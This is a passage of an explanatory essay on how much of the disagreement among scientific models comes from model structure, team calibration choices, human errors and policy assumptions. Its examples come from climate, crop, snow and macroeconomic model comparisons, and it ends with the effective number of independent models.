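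With the five remaining numbers, the scenario alone explains 74% of the variance and the model alone explains 62%. These add up to more than 100% because they overlap. If the scenario is added after the model, it explains only a further 37%. The Shapley–Owen method averages over the two orders, which gives the scenario (74 + 37)/2, or about 56%. The model explains 62% if it comes first and 25% if it comes second, so it gets about 44%. Less than 1% stays unexplained. The one missing run has raised the model's share from 26% to 44%.

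Al Khourdajie, Skea and Green (2024), in *Climate ambition, background scenario or the model*, applied this method to 126 runs of six integrated assessment models. Their three factors were climate ambition (A), which they measured by total carbon dioxide emissions over the century, the socioeconomic pathway (P), which sets population and economic growth, and the model (M). They ran a regression for every combination of factors and recorded R², the fraction of the variance that the regression explains. The contribution of ambition is

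⅓ R²(A) + ⅙ [R²(A,P) − R²(P)] + ⅙ [R²(A,M) − R²(M)] + ⅓ [R²(A,P,M) − R²(P,M)]

Three factors can enter the regression in six orders. Ambition enters first in two of them and last in two, so each of those terms has a weight of one third. It enters second once after P and once after M, so each of those terms has a weight of one sixth. The three contributions add up to the R² of the full regression. Whatever the full regression can't explain, including interactions, remains as a residual.

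Al Khourdajie and colleagues agree with the Sobol analysis on the main points. Ambition accounts for most of the variation in fossil fuel use without carbon capture, and for much of the variation in renewables as a group. The model matters most for wind and hydro.

The two analyses differ most on population and economic growth. In the IPCC database, over 90% of the runs assume the same middle-of-the-road pathway, so differences in growth could explain little of the spread. In the 126 runs, which cover five pathways fairly evenly, the pathway is the largest source of variation in energy use by homes and businesses. A factor's small share of the spread may only mean that the scenarios hardly varied it.

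The residuals account for about a third of the variance in nuclear power, because some models project many more reactors under strict targets, but only in some pathways. The models therefore don't give policymakers a general answer about how much nuclear power a strict target requires. For the carbon price in 2100, the residuals account for more than half of the variance.

The split also depends on the variable. The strictness of the target explains little of the variation in total electricity use, but more than half of the variation in electricity's share of final energy. Under strict targets, people switch from fuels to electricity but also use energy more efficiently, and these two effects nearly cancel in the total.

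### What goes into the model share

A large model share shows that the models differ, but not how. In *Identifying energy model fingerprints in mitigation scenarios*, Dekker, Daioglou and colleagues (2023) tried to describe the differences among eight energy models. All eight ran ten scenarios for Europe. One had only current policies, and the other nine had a carbon price that rose from $130 a ton in 2025 to $580 in 2050, most of them with an extra condition such as a limit on bioenergy. The researchers calculated 24 indicators, including hydrogen use and how far emissions fell, and measured how many standard deviations each model lay from the median of all the results. They call the resulting profile a fingerprint.

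On many indicators, results varied more between models than between scenarios. In REMIND, the carbon price cut emissions by 1.8 standard deviations more than the median, mainly by replacing fossil fuels with renewables and electricity. In TIAM-ECN, the cut was 1.6 standard deviations smaller than the median, and fossil fuel use remained higher. In IMAGE, the cut was also larger than the median, but relied on carbon capture.

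Dekker and colleagues found no clear link between how a model behaves and its type, such as whether it solves for the whole period at once or one year at a time. Eight models are too few to rule out a link, though two earlier studies also found none. Fingerprints can't reveal a bias that all the models share, because each is relative to the rest of the group. Some of the differences may not be errors, since a country can reach the same target with several different energy systems.

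The lack of a link to model type suggests that much of the model share comes from finer choices modelers make, such as cost assumptions, limits on how fast a technology can grow, and calibration. The methods above count these choices as part of the model. Lehner and colleagues say that their model term reflects what each center decided while building and tuning its model, and that it mixes parameter values with structural differences. They couldn't separate the two because that would take runs from several models, each with many different parameter values.

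Analysts also choose what counts as a model. In the Sobol analysis, all versions of a model counted as one, so a change that a team made between versions falls under "other assumptions", while the same change made by another team counts as a model difference. With one team per model, the 26% in the small example could come entirely from differences in model structure or entirely from differences between teams.

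## Separating the team's choices from the model's structure

To measure the team effect, organizers need several teams to run the same model on the same data, so that differences between their results can't come from the equations.

In *Why is there so much variability in crop multi-model studies?*, Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues (2025) made what seems to be the first full measurement of this effect. It was possible partly by luck. AgMIP, the crop modelers' comparison project, accepted every group that volunteered for three wheat studies, and a few of the models were used by more than one group. The researchers used this overlap to estimate how much of the spread came from the teams.

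### Three studies of wheat

The groups predicted when wheat would reach certain stages of growth, such as stem elongation and heading, when the ear appears. Two studies used the French varieties Apache and Bermude and had 27 groups each. The third used an Australian variety, Janz, and had 28 groups. Every group received the same weather, soil and farming data, and the observed dates for some fields. Each group calibrated its model in its usual way and then predicted the dates for fields at other sites in other years.

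In the French studies, four groups ran one model, three ran another and two ran a third. In the Australian study, the numbers were three, three and two. Each of the other models had a single group.

Wallach and colleagues describe each prediction with the equation

y = μ + α(s) + β(s,p)

Here y could be the number of days from sowing to heading in one field, and μ is the overall average. The term α(s) is the shift due to the model's structure s, and β(s,p) is the further shift due to p, the parameter values that one group chose for that structure. The second shift is nested within the first because each model has its own parameters, so a group can't directly reuse values from a different model. The equation has no error term because a computer's output contains no measurement error. The total variance is the variance of α plus the variance of β.

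This is a random-effects model, which treats the participating models and groups as a sample of all those that experts would accept. It therefore also estimates how much other models and groups would probably differ.

In the wheat field example, teams A and B projected yield losses of 4% and 8% with model X, and teams C and D projected 12% and 16% with model Y. Each result is 2 percentage points from its pair's average, so the team variance is (4 + 4)/1 = 8. The divisor is one less than the number of results because each pair is a sample. The two models' averages, 6 and 14, have a variance of 32, calculated the same way. Averaging two teams only halves the team variance, so 4 of the 32 still comes from the teams, which leaves a structural variance of 28. The team share is therefore 8/(8 + 28), or 22%, slightly more than the 20% from simply dividing up the spread.

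If the number of groups per model varies, as it did here, software finds the two variances by iteration. The results for the stages after the seedlings emerged were:

| Variety | Stage | Team variance (days²) | Structure variance (days²) | Team share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | Stem elongation | 52.94 | 4.29 | 93% |
| | Heading | 26.77 | 9.65 | 81% |
| Bermude | Stem elongation | 71.25 | 10.86 | 92% |
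| | Heading | 36.41 | 12.73 | 80% |
| Janz | Stem elongation | 102.88 | 45.74 | 66% |
| | Flowering | 47.10 | 48.40 | 49% |
| | Maturity | 30.30 | 90.71 | 24% |

In the first row, the team share is 52.94/(52.94 + 4.29), or 92.5%. The published figure is 93% because Wallach and colleagues calculated the share for each field and then averaged them. The square roots of the two variances give standard deviations in the predicted date of about seven days from the teams' choices and about two days from the models' structure.

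The seven team shares average 69%, which leaves 31% for structure, but they differ widely between the countries. The team share was at least 80% in every French case but averaged 46% in the Australian study, where structure mattered about three times as much as the team for the date of maturity. The two French studies also used the same sites and sowing dates. With a different mix of data sets, the overall average could easily have been 50% or 80%.

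For the date of emergence, the groups had no observations to fit and had to use default values, and the team share averaged only 41%. Calibration data probably increased the team share because they gave the groups more decisions to make.

Earlier crop studies generally found that model structure mattered more than parameters. In those studies, a single group produced many sets of parameter values for each model, for instance by drawing 50 sets from an assumed range. This method leaves out much of the difference between real teams, such as which parameters each team decides to adjust.

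### How far to trust the 69%

A second estimate came from 19 groups that calibrated their models twice, once in their usual way and once with a common procedure. Suppose a group's two predictions for a field differ by 10 days. Each is 5 days from their average, so the variance is 25 + 25 = 50. Averaging these variances over all the groups again gave a team share of 69%. Wallach and colleagues had to reuse the structure variance from the first estimate, which makes the match less impressive, but the team variance now came from every participating model instead of just three. Across both estimates, the share ranged from 24% to 93% and was above half in 11 of 14 cases.

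The first estimate relies on very few groups. In the French studies, at most nine groups used a model that another group also used. That gives only six independent differences between teams, with three from the model used by four groups, two from the model used by three and one from the model used by two. If team effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from six differences runs from about 0.4 to 4.9 times the estimate. Averaging over many fields only partly reduces this uncertainty, because the same nine groups made the predictions for all of them.

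*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a similar problem with data from the 73 teams in Breznau and colleagues' immigration study. The paper estimates the share of variation between teams that 15 recorded decisions can explain. In a subsample of 20 teams, the estimate was unstable and rose to about 81%, so the analysis used the full set of teams.

The wheat method also assumes that the team effect is equally large in every model, since it applies an estimate from three shared models to nearly 20 others. Wallach and colleagues counted each model name as one structure, but groups may run different versions of a model, so part of the apparent team effect could come from differences in equations. The groups were volunteers, so their models form an ensemble of opportunity that may not include the full range of plausible structures. No one knows whether the result holds for yield,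 which takes more equations to simulate and is harder to calibrate.

An organizer can better estimate the effect of teams' choices by spreading duplicate teams over many models. The number of independent differences between teams using the same model is the number of teams minus the number of models. If 24 teams ran 12 models, with two teams to each model, there would be 12 differences, twice as many as the 27 teams in France provided.

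### How modelers choose parameters

The organizers of the wheat studies also gave the groups a questionnaire, and the answers show how groups with the same data and equations got different results. For the Australian fields, every group received the dates of many growth stages but had to predict only three. *The chaos in calibrating crop models* (Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues, 2021) describes three groups that used the same model and all minimized the sum of squared errors. One group fitted the three required stages, another fitted only two of them, and the third added further stages. All these choices are defensible. Fitting only the required stages focuses the calibration on the dates to be predicted, while adding stages makes it harder for a model to get the final date right through errors that cancel.

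Albanito, McBey and colleagues (2022), in *How Modelers Model*, surveyed and interviewed 20 modelers from another comparison, which covered crop yields, grassland growth and nitrous oxide emissions from soil. Between them, the modelers had used 12 types of model. The organizers had released the data in five stages, starting with basic facts about each site and ending with the measurements the models were supposed to reproduce.

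In the first two stages, the modelers calibrated their models from experience and from what they expected the results to look like. In the last three, most used trial and error, changing a parameter, running the model, and comparing the output with the measurements until the fit seemed good enough. Only one modeler consistently used Bayesian calibration, which starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and uses the data to work out which are more likely.

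Choosing parameter values by trial and error is risky because many sets of values can fit the same data. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024) produced 500 calibrated versions of a model for each data set, and all fitted about equally well. In one example with three species, two versions with very similar parameter values gave quite different forecasts after only three time steps, and two versions with very different values gave matching forecasts.

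Albanito and colleagues also asked the modelers which input variable in each pair mattered more. Modelers who used the same model agreed little about how important soil data, farming practices and site measurements were. The ratings of some variables, such as soil temperature and the length of the experiment, depended on how many years of experience the modeler had.

Only three of the 12 model types had more than one user in the survey, and the ratings are opinions that the modelers gave after the comparison, not records of what they changed. Albanito and colleagues suspect that releasing the data gradually made the modelers' decisions less consistent. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of modelers who received all the data at once. Organizers could get better evidence with little extra work by asking each team to note which parameters it changes during calibration and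 why it stops.

### One procedure for every team

If much of the spread comes from calibration, the obvious remedy is for every team to calibrate the same way. Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Proposal and extensive test of a calibration protocol for crop phenology models* with the 19 teams that calibrated twice, which used 16 different models between them.

In the common procedure, each team first adjusts a few parameters that shift the predicted dates by about the same amount in every field. Usually these are the amounts of accumulated warmth that the plant needs to reach each stage. The team then tries other parameters one at a time, in order of expected importance, and keeps a parameter only if adjusting it lowers the Bayesian information criterion:

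BIC = n ln(MSE) + p ln(n)

Here n is the number of observations, MSE is the mean squared error, and p is the number of adjusted parameters. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with each additional parameter.

One team had 28 observations for the Apache variety, from two dates in each of 14 fields. When it adjusted two parameters, its squared errors added up to 405 and the BIC was 81.47. Adjusting a third parameter, the number of cold days the plant needs, reduced the sum to 349 and the BIC to 80.64, so the team kept that adjustment. Also adjusting the roots' sensitivity to drought reduced the sum to 322 but raised the BIC to 81.71, so the team returned that parameter to its default. A modeler working by trial and error might well have kept the last adjustment because it improved the fit.

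On fields the teams had not seen, the standard deviation of their predictions fell by 22%, which is a drop of roughly 39% in variance. Prediction error fell by 11% on average, but only 60% of the teams improved. The gain was clear for the French varieties, but for the Australian variety only 10 of 19 teams did better, and the average gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

The teams' combined prediction, the median, didn't improve. It was off by 5.7 days with the usual methods and 5.8 days with the common procedure. The procedure seems to have removed mainly errors that already cancelled out in the median. Anyone who used the spread to estimate the median's error would have become more confident, even though the median was no more accurate. Wallach and colleagues still see a benefit for ensembles, since a smaller spread makes the median depend less on which teams take part. They also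 point out that many studies use only one model or a few, and these gain from better individual predictions.

A shared procedure is an improvement if it makes predictions more accurate on data that no team has used. It did so for individual teams in France. Projections of the distant future can't be checked this way because no such data exist, and a narrower spread may only mean that every team now makes the same questionable choice. For instance, if all teams must report only the set of parameters that fits best, nobody reports other sets that fit almost as well but produce different projections.

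Teams' results can also converge because the teams have better data, which is much more reassuring. *Can Crop Models Identify Critical Gaps in Genetics, Environment, and Management Interactions?* compares 23 maize models at four sites. With little information for calibration, the middle half of the projected yields covered a range 2 to 4 tons per hectare wide. With much more information, the range narrowed to about 1 ton. Measurements had ruled out some parameter values, whereas a common procedure can rule them out merely by convention.

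The wheat project's organizers collected results from each team's usual calibration and from the common one, so they could see how much of the agreement came from the calibration procedure.

### Mistakes in code and set-up

Some of the team effect comes from mistakes rather than choices. Wallach and colleagues treat as plausible any parameter values that a practicing group submits, which would include values with typing errors. When only one team runs a model, a bug is indistinguishable from a structural difference.

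Menard, Essery and colleagues (2021), in *Scientific and Human Errors in a Snow Model Intercomparison*, compared 27 snow models from 22 teams at seven sites in Europe, North America and Japan. They expected that more sites and more years of data would reveal which processes the models got wrong. Instead they ran into the same problems as earlier comparisons over 24 years, such as how much sunlight snow reflects, together with a large number of human errors. They found many of these by looking for results that made no physical sense:

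| What looked wrong | Cause |
|---|---|
| A model gave identical results at two sites | The team had used the wrong weather file for one of them |
| Snow never held more than 1,000 mm of water | The code contained an upper limit |
| Snow at a Swiss site didn't melt in some summers | The code accidentally cut the snow surface off from the air |
| Snow reflected too much sunlight | The team had used universal time instead of local time |
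| Snow reflected too little sunlight | The code used the site's longitude incorrectly |

Menard and colleagues list 12 errors and who found them. The people analyzing the results found ten, and the modeling teams found only two. One error, a mismatch in the starting hour between sites, affected every model, so comparing the models would not have exposed it.

The organizers encouraged teams to correct their errors and resubmit, and the teams behind 16 of 26 models did so, some more than once. The organizers excluded one further model because its team couldn't find the cause of some very large errors. Before correction, the error in the amount of snow was up to five times as high. A reader of the first submissions would have blamed the physics in those models for the teams' mistakes.

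Such slips are easy to make. The configuration files of JULES, a British land model, contain about 800 switches and parameters, and its team had to resubmit several times before tracing large errors to one poorly documented setting. It took 63 papers and technical reports to describe how the 27 models handle seven aspects of snow. When Menard and colleagues asked the teams to check the references, some teams named the wrong papers, and a few discovered that parts of their models had never been described. The check also exposed some of the errors.

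Some odd set-ups were deliberate. Eleven models allowed the ground to be partly bare, which makes sense for a large grid square but not for a single point under deep snow. Some teams had kept their global simulation settings to test them, and the protocol didn't tell them to change anything. This made it hard to compare how much sunlight the models' snow reflected, which an extra sentence in the protocol could have prevented.

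O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, explains why errors are harder to trace between models than within one. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", to make no more than one change at a time. A single institution can follow this rule with its own model. For example, scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran their model nearly 300 times to find out why new emissions data made it too warm, and traced the problem to how it forms clouds. But models from different institutions differ in many ways at once, and knowledge of how each was tuned mostly stays with the team that built it.

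Two teams with the same model can follow Schneider's rule much more closely. If team B runs the model with team A's parameter values and gets A's result, the difference came from the parameters. If not, the teams can exchange their other input files and settings one at a time until the results match, then decide whether they have found a mistake or a choice that both would defend.

O'Loughlin also proposes that modelers compile an "error repertoire", a list of known errors to help diagnose later ones. The list of snow errors would be a good start, but it depends on people admitting their mistakes. In an interview for *Highlighted Paper*, a post on a European Geosciences Union blog, Menard says she was unsure how the teams would react to her draft but found them enthusiastic. She wants modelers to publish the mistakes they make during development so that others can avoid them.

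Even a good list would be incomplete, because analysts tend to look for mistakes where a result seems strange, and so can easily miss a bug that happens to move a model closer to the measurements. Organizers could roughly estimate how many such bugs remain by checking a few ordinary-looking submissions as thoroughly as the odd ones.

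## Tracing disagreement to an assumption: macroeconomic policy models

Two teams that run the same model can exchange settings one at a time until they find the one that separates their results. This is rarely possible with different models, but macroeconomists can do something similar. Most of their policy models run quickly and contain an equation for the central bank's behavior, so an economist can replace that equation in every model and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

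Much of this work concerns the fiscal multiplier, the change in a country's output for each extra unit of government spending. If the government spends an extra $100 billion and output rises by $160 billion, the multiplier is 1.6. A multiplier above 1 means private spending rises too, and one below 1 means government purchases displace some private spending.

### Two estimates of one stimulus

In January 2009, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, two economists joining the Obama administration, estimated that extra government purchases worth 1% of GDP would raise US GDP by 1.6%. By their figures, a package about the size of the coming stimulus act would raise it by 3.6%. They averaged results from FRB/US, a large Federal Reserve model, and from a private forecasting firm.

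In *New Keynesian versus Old Keynesian Government Spending Multipliers*, Cogan, Cwik, Taylor and Wieland (2010) put the act's spending into a different model, which Frank Smets and Raf Wouters had estimated from US data. Cwik and Wieland (2009) report in *Keynesian Government Spending Multipliers and Spillovers in the Euro Area* that the effect on GDP was one-sixth as large, or about 0.6%.

The two kinds of model treat households differently. In the textbook Keynesian account, households spend a fixed share c of any extra income. That spending becomes other people's income, and they spend the same share of it in turn. The multiplier is therefore 1 + c + c² + …, or 1/(1 − c), which is 1.6 when c is 0.375. The Smets–Wouters model is New Keynesian, meaning prices and wages adjust slowly but households and firms plan ahead. Households expect the government to raise taxes later to pay for the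 stimulus, so they save more now.

But the two teams also made different assumptions about the Federal Reserve. Romer and Bernstein assumed that it would keep its interest rate constant. Cogan's team replied that a permanently fixed rate makes a New Keynesian model unstable, and assumed instead that the Federal Reserve would keep the rate from rising for one or two years and then return to its usual behavior. The gap between 3.6% and 0.6% therefore reflects differences in both the models and the assumed monetary policy.

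### The central bank's response

Extra government spending raises demand, and with it inflation. Suppose inflation rises by half a percentage point and the central bank eventually raises its interest rate by two points for every point that inflation rises. The interest rate goes up by one point, so the real rate (the interest rate minus inflation) goes up by half a point. Borrowing becomes more expensive, and households and firms put off some spending. If the bank leaves its rate alone, the real rate falls by half a point instead, and households and firms bring spending forward.

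Hagedorn, Manovskii and Mitman (2019), in *The Fiscal Multiplier*, show how much this can matter within a single model. They calculated the multiplier for two ways of setting the interest rate and two ways of paying for the spending:

| | Government borrows | Government raises taxes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank holds its rate fixed | 1.34 | 0.61 |
| Central bank follows a rule | 0.66 | 0.54 |

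Fixing the interest rate adds 0.68 to the multiplier if the government borrows but only 0.07 if it taxes. An economist who varied the interest rate assumption only in the tax-financed case would conclude that it hardly matters. Seeing the interaction requires all four combinations, as with child vaccination and the new variant in the epidemic scenarios.

In 2009 the practical question was how long the Federal Reserve's rate would stay at zero. Lindé (2010), in *Discussion of New Keynesian versus Old Keynesian Government Spending Multipliers*, notes that Cogan's team ran the Smets–Wouters model forward from early 2009 and found that the rate would stay there for two quarters. Lindé, then at the Federal Reserve, fitted a simple statistical model to the data available at the end of 2008 and estimated eight quarters or more. The difference matters because the effect of government spending grows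 faster than the time spent at zero. Each additional quarter at zero lets expected inflation build up, which lowers the real rate in all the earlier quarters too.

The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero until December 2015, which favors Lindé on this point, although the multiplier depends on what people expected in 2009, not on what happened later. Lindé also points out that a large enough stimulus ends the period of near-zero rates sooner. The last dollar spent then has less effect than the first, so a multiplier calculated for a small package overstates the effect of a large one.

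### How long the spending lasts, and who spends

Suppose a government borrows $100 billion to fund extra purchases for one year and pays 3% real interest on the debt indefinitely. Taxpayers owe about $3 billion a year. If the government instead raises its purchases by $100 billion a year permanently, taxpayers will eventually owe about $100 billion a year, and households that look ahead will cut their own spending far more. In *Effects of Fiscal Stimulus in Structural Models* (2010), Kumhof, Muir and colleagues found this pattern in seven models that policy institutions use. Stimulus worked best with some persistence and an accommodating central bank, but the initial multiplier was much lower if people thought the spending was permanent.

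Delaying spending can do harm for the same reason. Cwik and Wieland postponed to 2010 the purchases that euro area governments had planned for the first half of 2009. In three of their five models, GDP fell in the first half of 2009 because households were already saving for the taxes before any government money arrived.

Some households can't save or borrow, and spend whatever they earn. If they receive a share λ of all income, and nobody else changes their spending, the multiplier is 1/(1 − λ), which is 1.33 for a share of 25% and 2 for a share of 50%. In a full model it is lower because other households do change their spending. In the European Commission's QUEST model, 35% of euro area households were of this kind, and private spending still fell when the government spent more. Lindé reports that a share of about 50% can raise the multiplier substantially. The assumed share therefore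 affects the multiplier, but within the range economists consider realistic it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### An outlier among six models

Coenen, Erceg and colleagues, in *Effects of Fiscal Stimulus in Structural Models*, the version of the seven-model study that appeared in a journal in 2012, ran the US stimulus through six models. They used the same timetable of purchases as Cogan's team and three assumptions about how long the central bank would hold its rate. One model was the Smets–Wouters model from Cogan's paper, and the others were these:

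| Model | Share of US households that spend all their income | Rule's weight on inflation | Rule's weight on the output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEE (academic) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| GEM (Bank of Canada) | 15% | 1.9 | 0 |
| FRB/US (Federal Reserve) | 40%, for nondurable goods only | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| SIGMA (Federal Reserve) | 47% | 2.0 | 0 |
| GIMF (IMF) | 25% | 2.0 | 0 |

The output gap is the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. The models' interest-rate rules differ, but holding the rate fixed for a year or two suspends them all, so they can't cause differences between the models during that time.

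John Taylor, one of Cogan's co-authors, described the results in Economics One's *New Model Validation of Stimulus Impacts* (2012). The four institutional models gave estimates close to those of Cogan's team, and the CEE model was a large outlier when the rate stayed fixed for two years. Taylor was defending his own estimate, but the four models include FRB/US, one of the two sources behind the figure of 1.6, so the choice of model alone can't explain the original gap. However, FRB/US can run with either backward-looking or forward-looking households, so naming the model doesn't specify all its assumptions.

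The CEE model has no households that spend everything they earn, so they can't explain why its result is an outlier. A more likely cause is how often firms reset their prices. In the CEE model, a firm has a 40% chance of resetting its price in a given quarter, so it does so every 2.5 quarters on average. In SIGMA the chance is 15%, which means a reset every 6.7 quarters on average. When prices respond faster, the stimulus raises inflation more, and with a fixed nominal interest rate the real rate falls further. Lindé found the same mechanism in a model close to Smets–Wouters, where making prices and wages about twice as responsive raised the multiplier substantially when the rate was stuck at zero. Confirming this explanation would require running the CEE model with SIGMA's price setting, because the two models also differ in other ways.

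Taylor saw the study as support for small multipliers, while Kumhof and colleagues summarized theirs as finding large multipliers for spending and targeted transfers. Both can be right, because the large multipliers apply to short programs that the central bank accommodates by holding its interest rate, and the US purchases were spread over several years, continuing after the rate hold ended. *IMF et al on Fiscal Stimulus* (Burke, 2010) quotes the study's first conclusion, that "there is no such thing as a simple fiscal multiplier".

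### One policy rule in many models

Comparisons like these used to take months, because each team had to run its own model. The Macroeconomic Model Data Base (MMB), which Volker Wieland's group in Frankfurt maintains, puts the models on one computing platform. *MMB release 3.4.1* (December 15, 2025) brought the total to 169 models.

To put one rule into many models, an economist first adds equations that translate each model's variables into common ones, such as annual inflation and the output gap. The next step is to delete the model's own interest rate equation and insert the common rule, written in the common variables. The models can then receive the same shock. Cwik and Wieland used a rule estimated from euro area data:

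r(t) = 0.66 r(t−1) + 0.66 π(t) + 0.10 y(t)

Here r is the interest rate, π is inflation and y is the output gap. If inflation rises by one point and stays there, the rate goes up by 0.66 points in the first quarter and eventually by 0.66/(1 − 0.66), or 1.94 points.

They put this rule into five models of the euro area and simulated purchases worth 0.80% of a year's GDP, with the delay described above and with interest rates fixed during 2009. They report the change in GDP minus the amount the government spent. Dividing that by 0.80 and adding 1 gives the cumulative multiplier:

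| Model | By early 2011 | By the end of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Smets–Wouters | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Small IMF model | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| QUEST | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Taylor | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| ECB area-wide model | 1.46 | 0.78 |

All five models had the same central bank and the same spending, so neither can explain the gap between 0.68 and 1.46, which Cwik and Wieland trace to expectations. In the ECB model, households and firms extrapolate from the past and don't anticipate taxes, so they spend more at first and the boom later turns into a slump. Cwik and Wieland cite earlier work that added forward-looking behavior to the same model and got a much smaller multiplier. The CEE diagnosis still lacks this kind of test.

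Fixing the interest rate during 2009 made little difference in these models, because the rule would hardly have raised it. The same assumption can dominate a comparison in which the stimulus is larger and the rate is fixed for longer.

### A change of rule that turns inflation into deflation

*Macroeconomic effects of carbon-intensive energy price changes* (Burgert, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, European Central Bank, February 2026) compares six models from central banks and international institutions. In one scenario, the price of carbon-intensive energy rises by 25% over ten years and stays there. This permanently lowers output, by around 0.9% on average after ten years. Whether the price rise causes inflation depends on the level of output that the central bank considers normal.

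Suppose output will end up 1% lower and has so far fallen by 0.5%. If the central bank's estimate of normal output adjusts gradually and has fallen by only 0.2%, the economy looks weak, and the bank keeps policy looser. If the bank already uses the final level as its benchmark, output looks 0.5% too high, and policy is tighter. On average across the models, inflation rose in the first case and fell in the second, by about 0.4 percentage points in the short term.

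As printed, the first rule gives the output gap a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of only 0.15. Unless the weights are a misprint, the teams changed the weight as well as the benchmark, so the test doesn't fully isolate the benchmark's effect. The plotted results for the second rule also omit the ECB's own model. The explanation is still convincing, because the real interest rate fell under the first rule and rose under the second, as it should if the benchmark is responsible.

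### Governments that believe different models

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, did much to establish the practice of running many models on one policy. In 1986 it brought together the teams behind 12 models of the world economy and had them simulate the same changes in government spending and monetary policy. The results were broadly consistent in showing that extra US government spending raises US output, but they differed on whether a US monetary expansion raises or lowers output abroad.

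Frankel and Rockett (1988), in *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers Do Not Agree on the True Model*, used these results to study deals between governments that believe different models. Each government judges a proposed deal by its own model, and both sign only if both expect to gain. Frankel and Rockett went through the combinations of the model the United States believes, the model the other countries believe and the model that is true. The governments could usually find a deal, but it left the United States better off in only a little more than half of the cases. Agreement on a policy is weak evidence that it will work, since two governments can sign the same deal for incompatible reasons.

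One response is to look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever model is right. Suppose rule A causes a loss of 1 in model X and 9 in model Y, while rule B causes a loss of 3 in both. A is best for anyone certain of X, but a central bank that doesn't know which model is right should prefer B. Taylor and Wieland's *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models* compared three well-known models of the US economy and found that an unexpected change in the interest rate had similar effects in all of them. Yet the best rule for one model could perform badly in another, and rules chosen by averaging over the models were more robust.

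### Agreement from a common core

Critics object that New Keynesian models agree too easily because they share a theory. The six energy models are a good example. After a temporary energy price rise, inflation rose by about 2 percentage points on average and output fell by 0.3%, and Burgert and colleagues call the findings relatively robust to the choice of model. But in all six, households and firms look ahead, and in the main runs of the scenario with a permanent price rise, they know the whole future path of energy prices. The researchers let the public doubt that the price rise would last in only one model. Inflation changed little, but the loss of output took longer to appear.

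Cwik and Wieland had answered the same objection by adding two models of different kinds to their three standard ones. This was a good reply because it showed that the result for the first two years depended on forward-looking behavior. They then sided with the forward-looking models, arguing that people do respond to a major policy change and noting that the ECB model's own builders considered it unsuitable for such questions. That argument rests on economics, and it is no stronger because four models agree against one. They also say that all five models show government spending significantly displacing private spending by the end, although the effect in QUEST is close to zero.

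Tariffs are a tougher test because macroeconomists and trade economists model them differently. *Modeling Trade Tensions*, by Bekkers, Hunt and colleagues, compares both kinds of model on the same scenario, in which the United States adds 10 percentage points to its tariffs on all Chinese goods and China retaliates in kind. The IMF, the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the European Commission used macroeconomic models, which include few industries but represent central banks and expectations in detail. The World Bank, the World Trade Organization and others used trade models, which include many industries. Most of these trade models assume that all workers and capital stay employed.

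All the macroeconomic models showed losses for both countries. Their short-run results varied widely, partly because they made different assumptions about which currency exporters set prices in and what governments did with the tariff revenue. Their long-run results mostly agreed. The trade models' results depended heavily on the assumption of full employment and on how easily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods. Bekkers and colleagues planned to repeat the experiments with the same values for key parameters, which would separate the effect of those values from that of the two theories. It would be useful to do the same for estimates of AI's effect on economic growth.

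The Macroeconomic Model Data Base has since added tariff models. Its latest release contains two tariff studies, each entered twice, once with a central bank that targets consumer prices and once with one that targets producer prices. The pairs are ideal for testing that one assumption, but the two studies count as four of the 169 models.

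## Counting how many independent models there are

The two tariff studies that count as four models are easy to spot because the database lists the variants side by side. Other duplicates are harder to find. Two climate models with different names, from different continents, may use the same code to calculate clouds. Users who treat every named model as independent, as in a plain average, will overestimate how much evidence they have.

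### Why twenty models can be worth three

Take n models that estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m models with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models, the number of independent models that would be worth as much as the related ones:

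m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 20 models and a correlation of 0.3, m is 20/6.7, or about 3. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 20 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The idea predates the large climate comparisons. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

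The correlation can't be estimated from the spread of the results. An error that all the models share moves every result by the same amount, so the spread reflects only the errors they don't share, which have a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². Suppose each model is typically off by 1°C and the correlation is 0.3. The variance among 20 models will then be about 0.7, and an analyst who assumes independence will calculate a standard error of √(0.7/20), or 0.19°C. The true standard error is √(1/2.99), or 0.58°C, three times as large.

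To estimate the correlation between models' errors, researchers have to compare the models with observations. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, did this for 24 models from CMIP3, the third phase of the main climate model comparison. They mapped each model's errors in 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, for 1979 to 1999. On average, the error maps of two models had a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity.

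They then counted the models with a formula that uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations:

m = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The count m ranges from 1, when all the error maps are identical and only one eigenvalue differs from zero, to n, when the maps are unrelated and all the eigenvalues are equal. For the 24 models, m was three to four. When Pennell and Reichler first removed the error pattern that the models had in common, m rose to 7.5, and a second method gave about 9. Removing the common error helps identify closely related models. The nine pairs whose remaining errors were still clearly correlated all came from the same center or shared code. But the common error is also the part that averaging can't reduce, so the lower count is a better guide to how far to trust the average.

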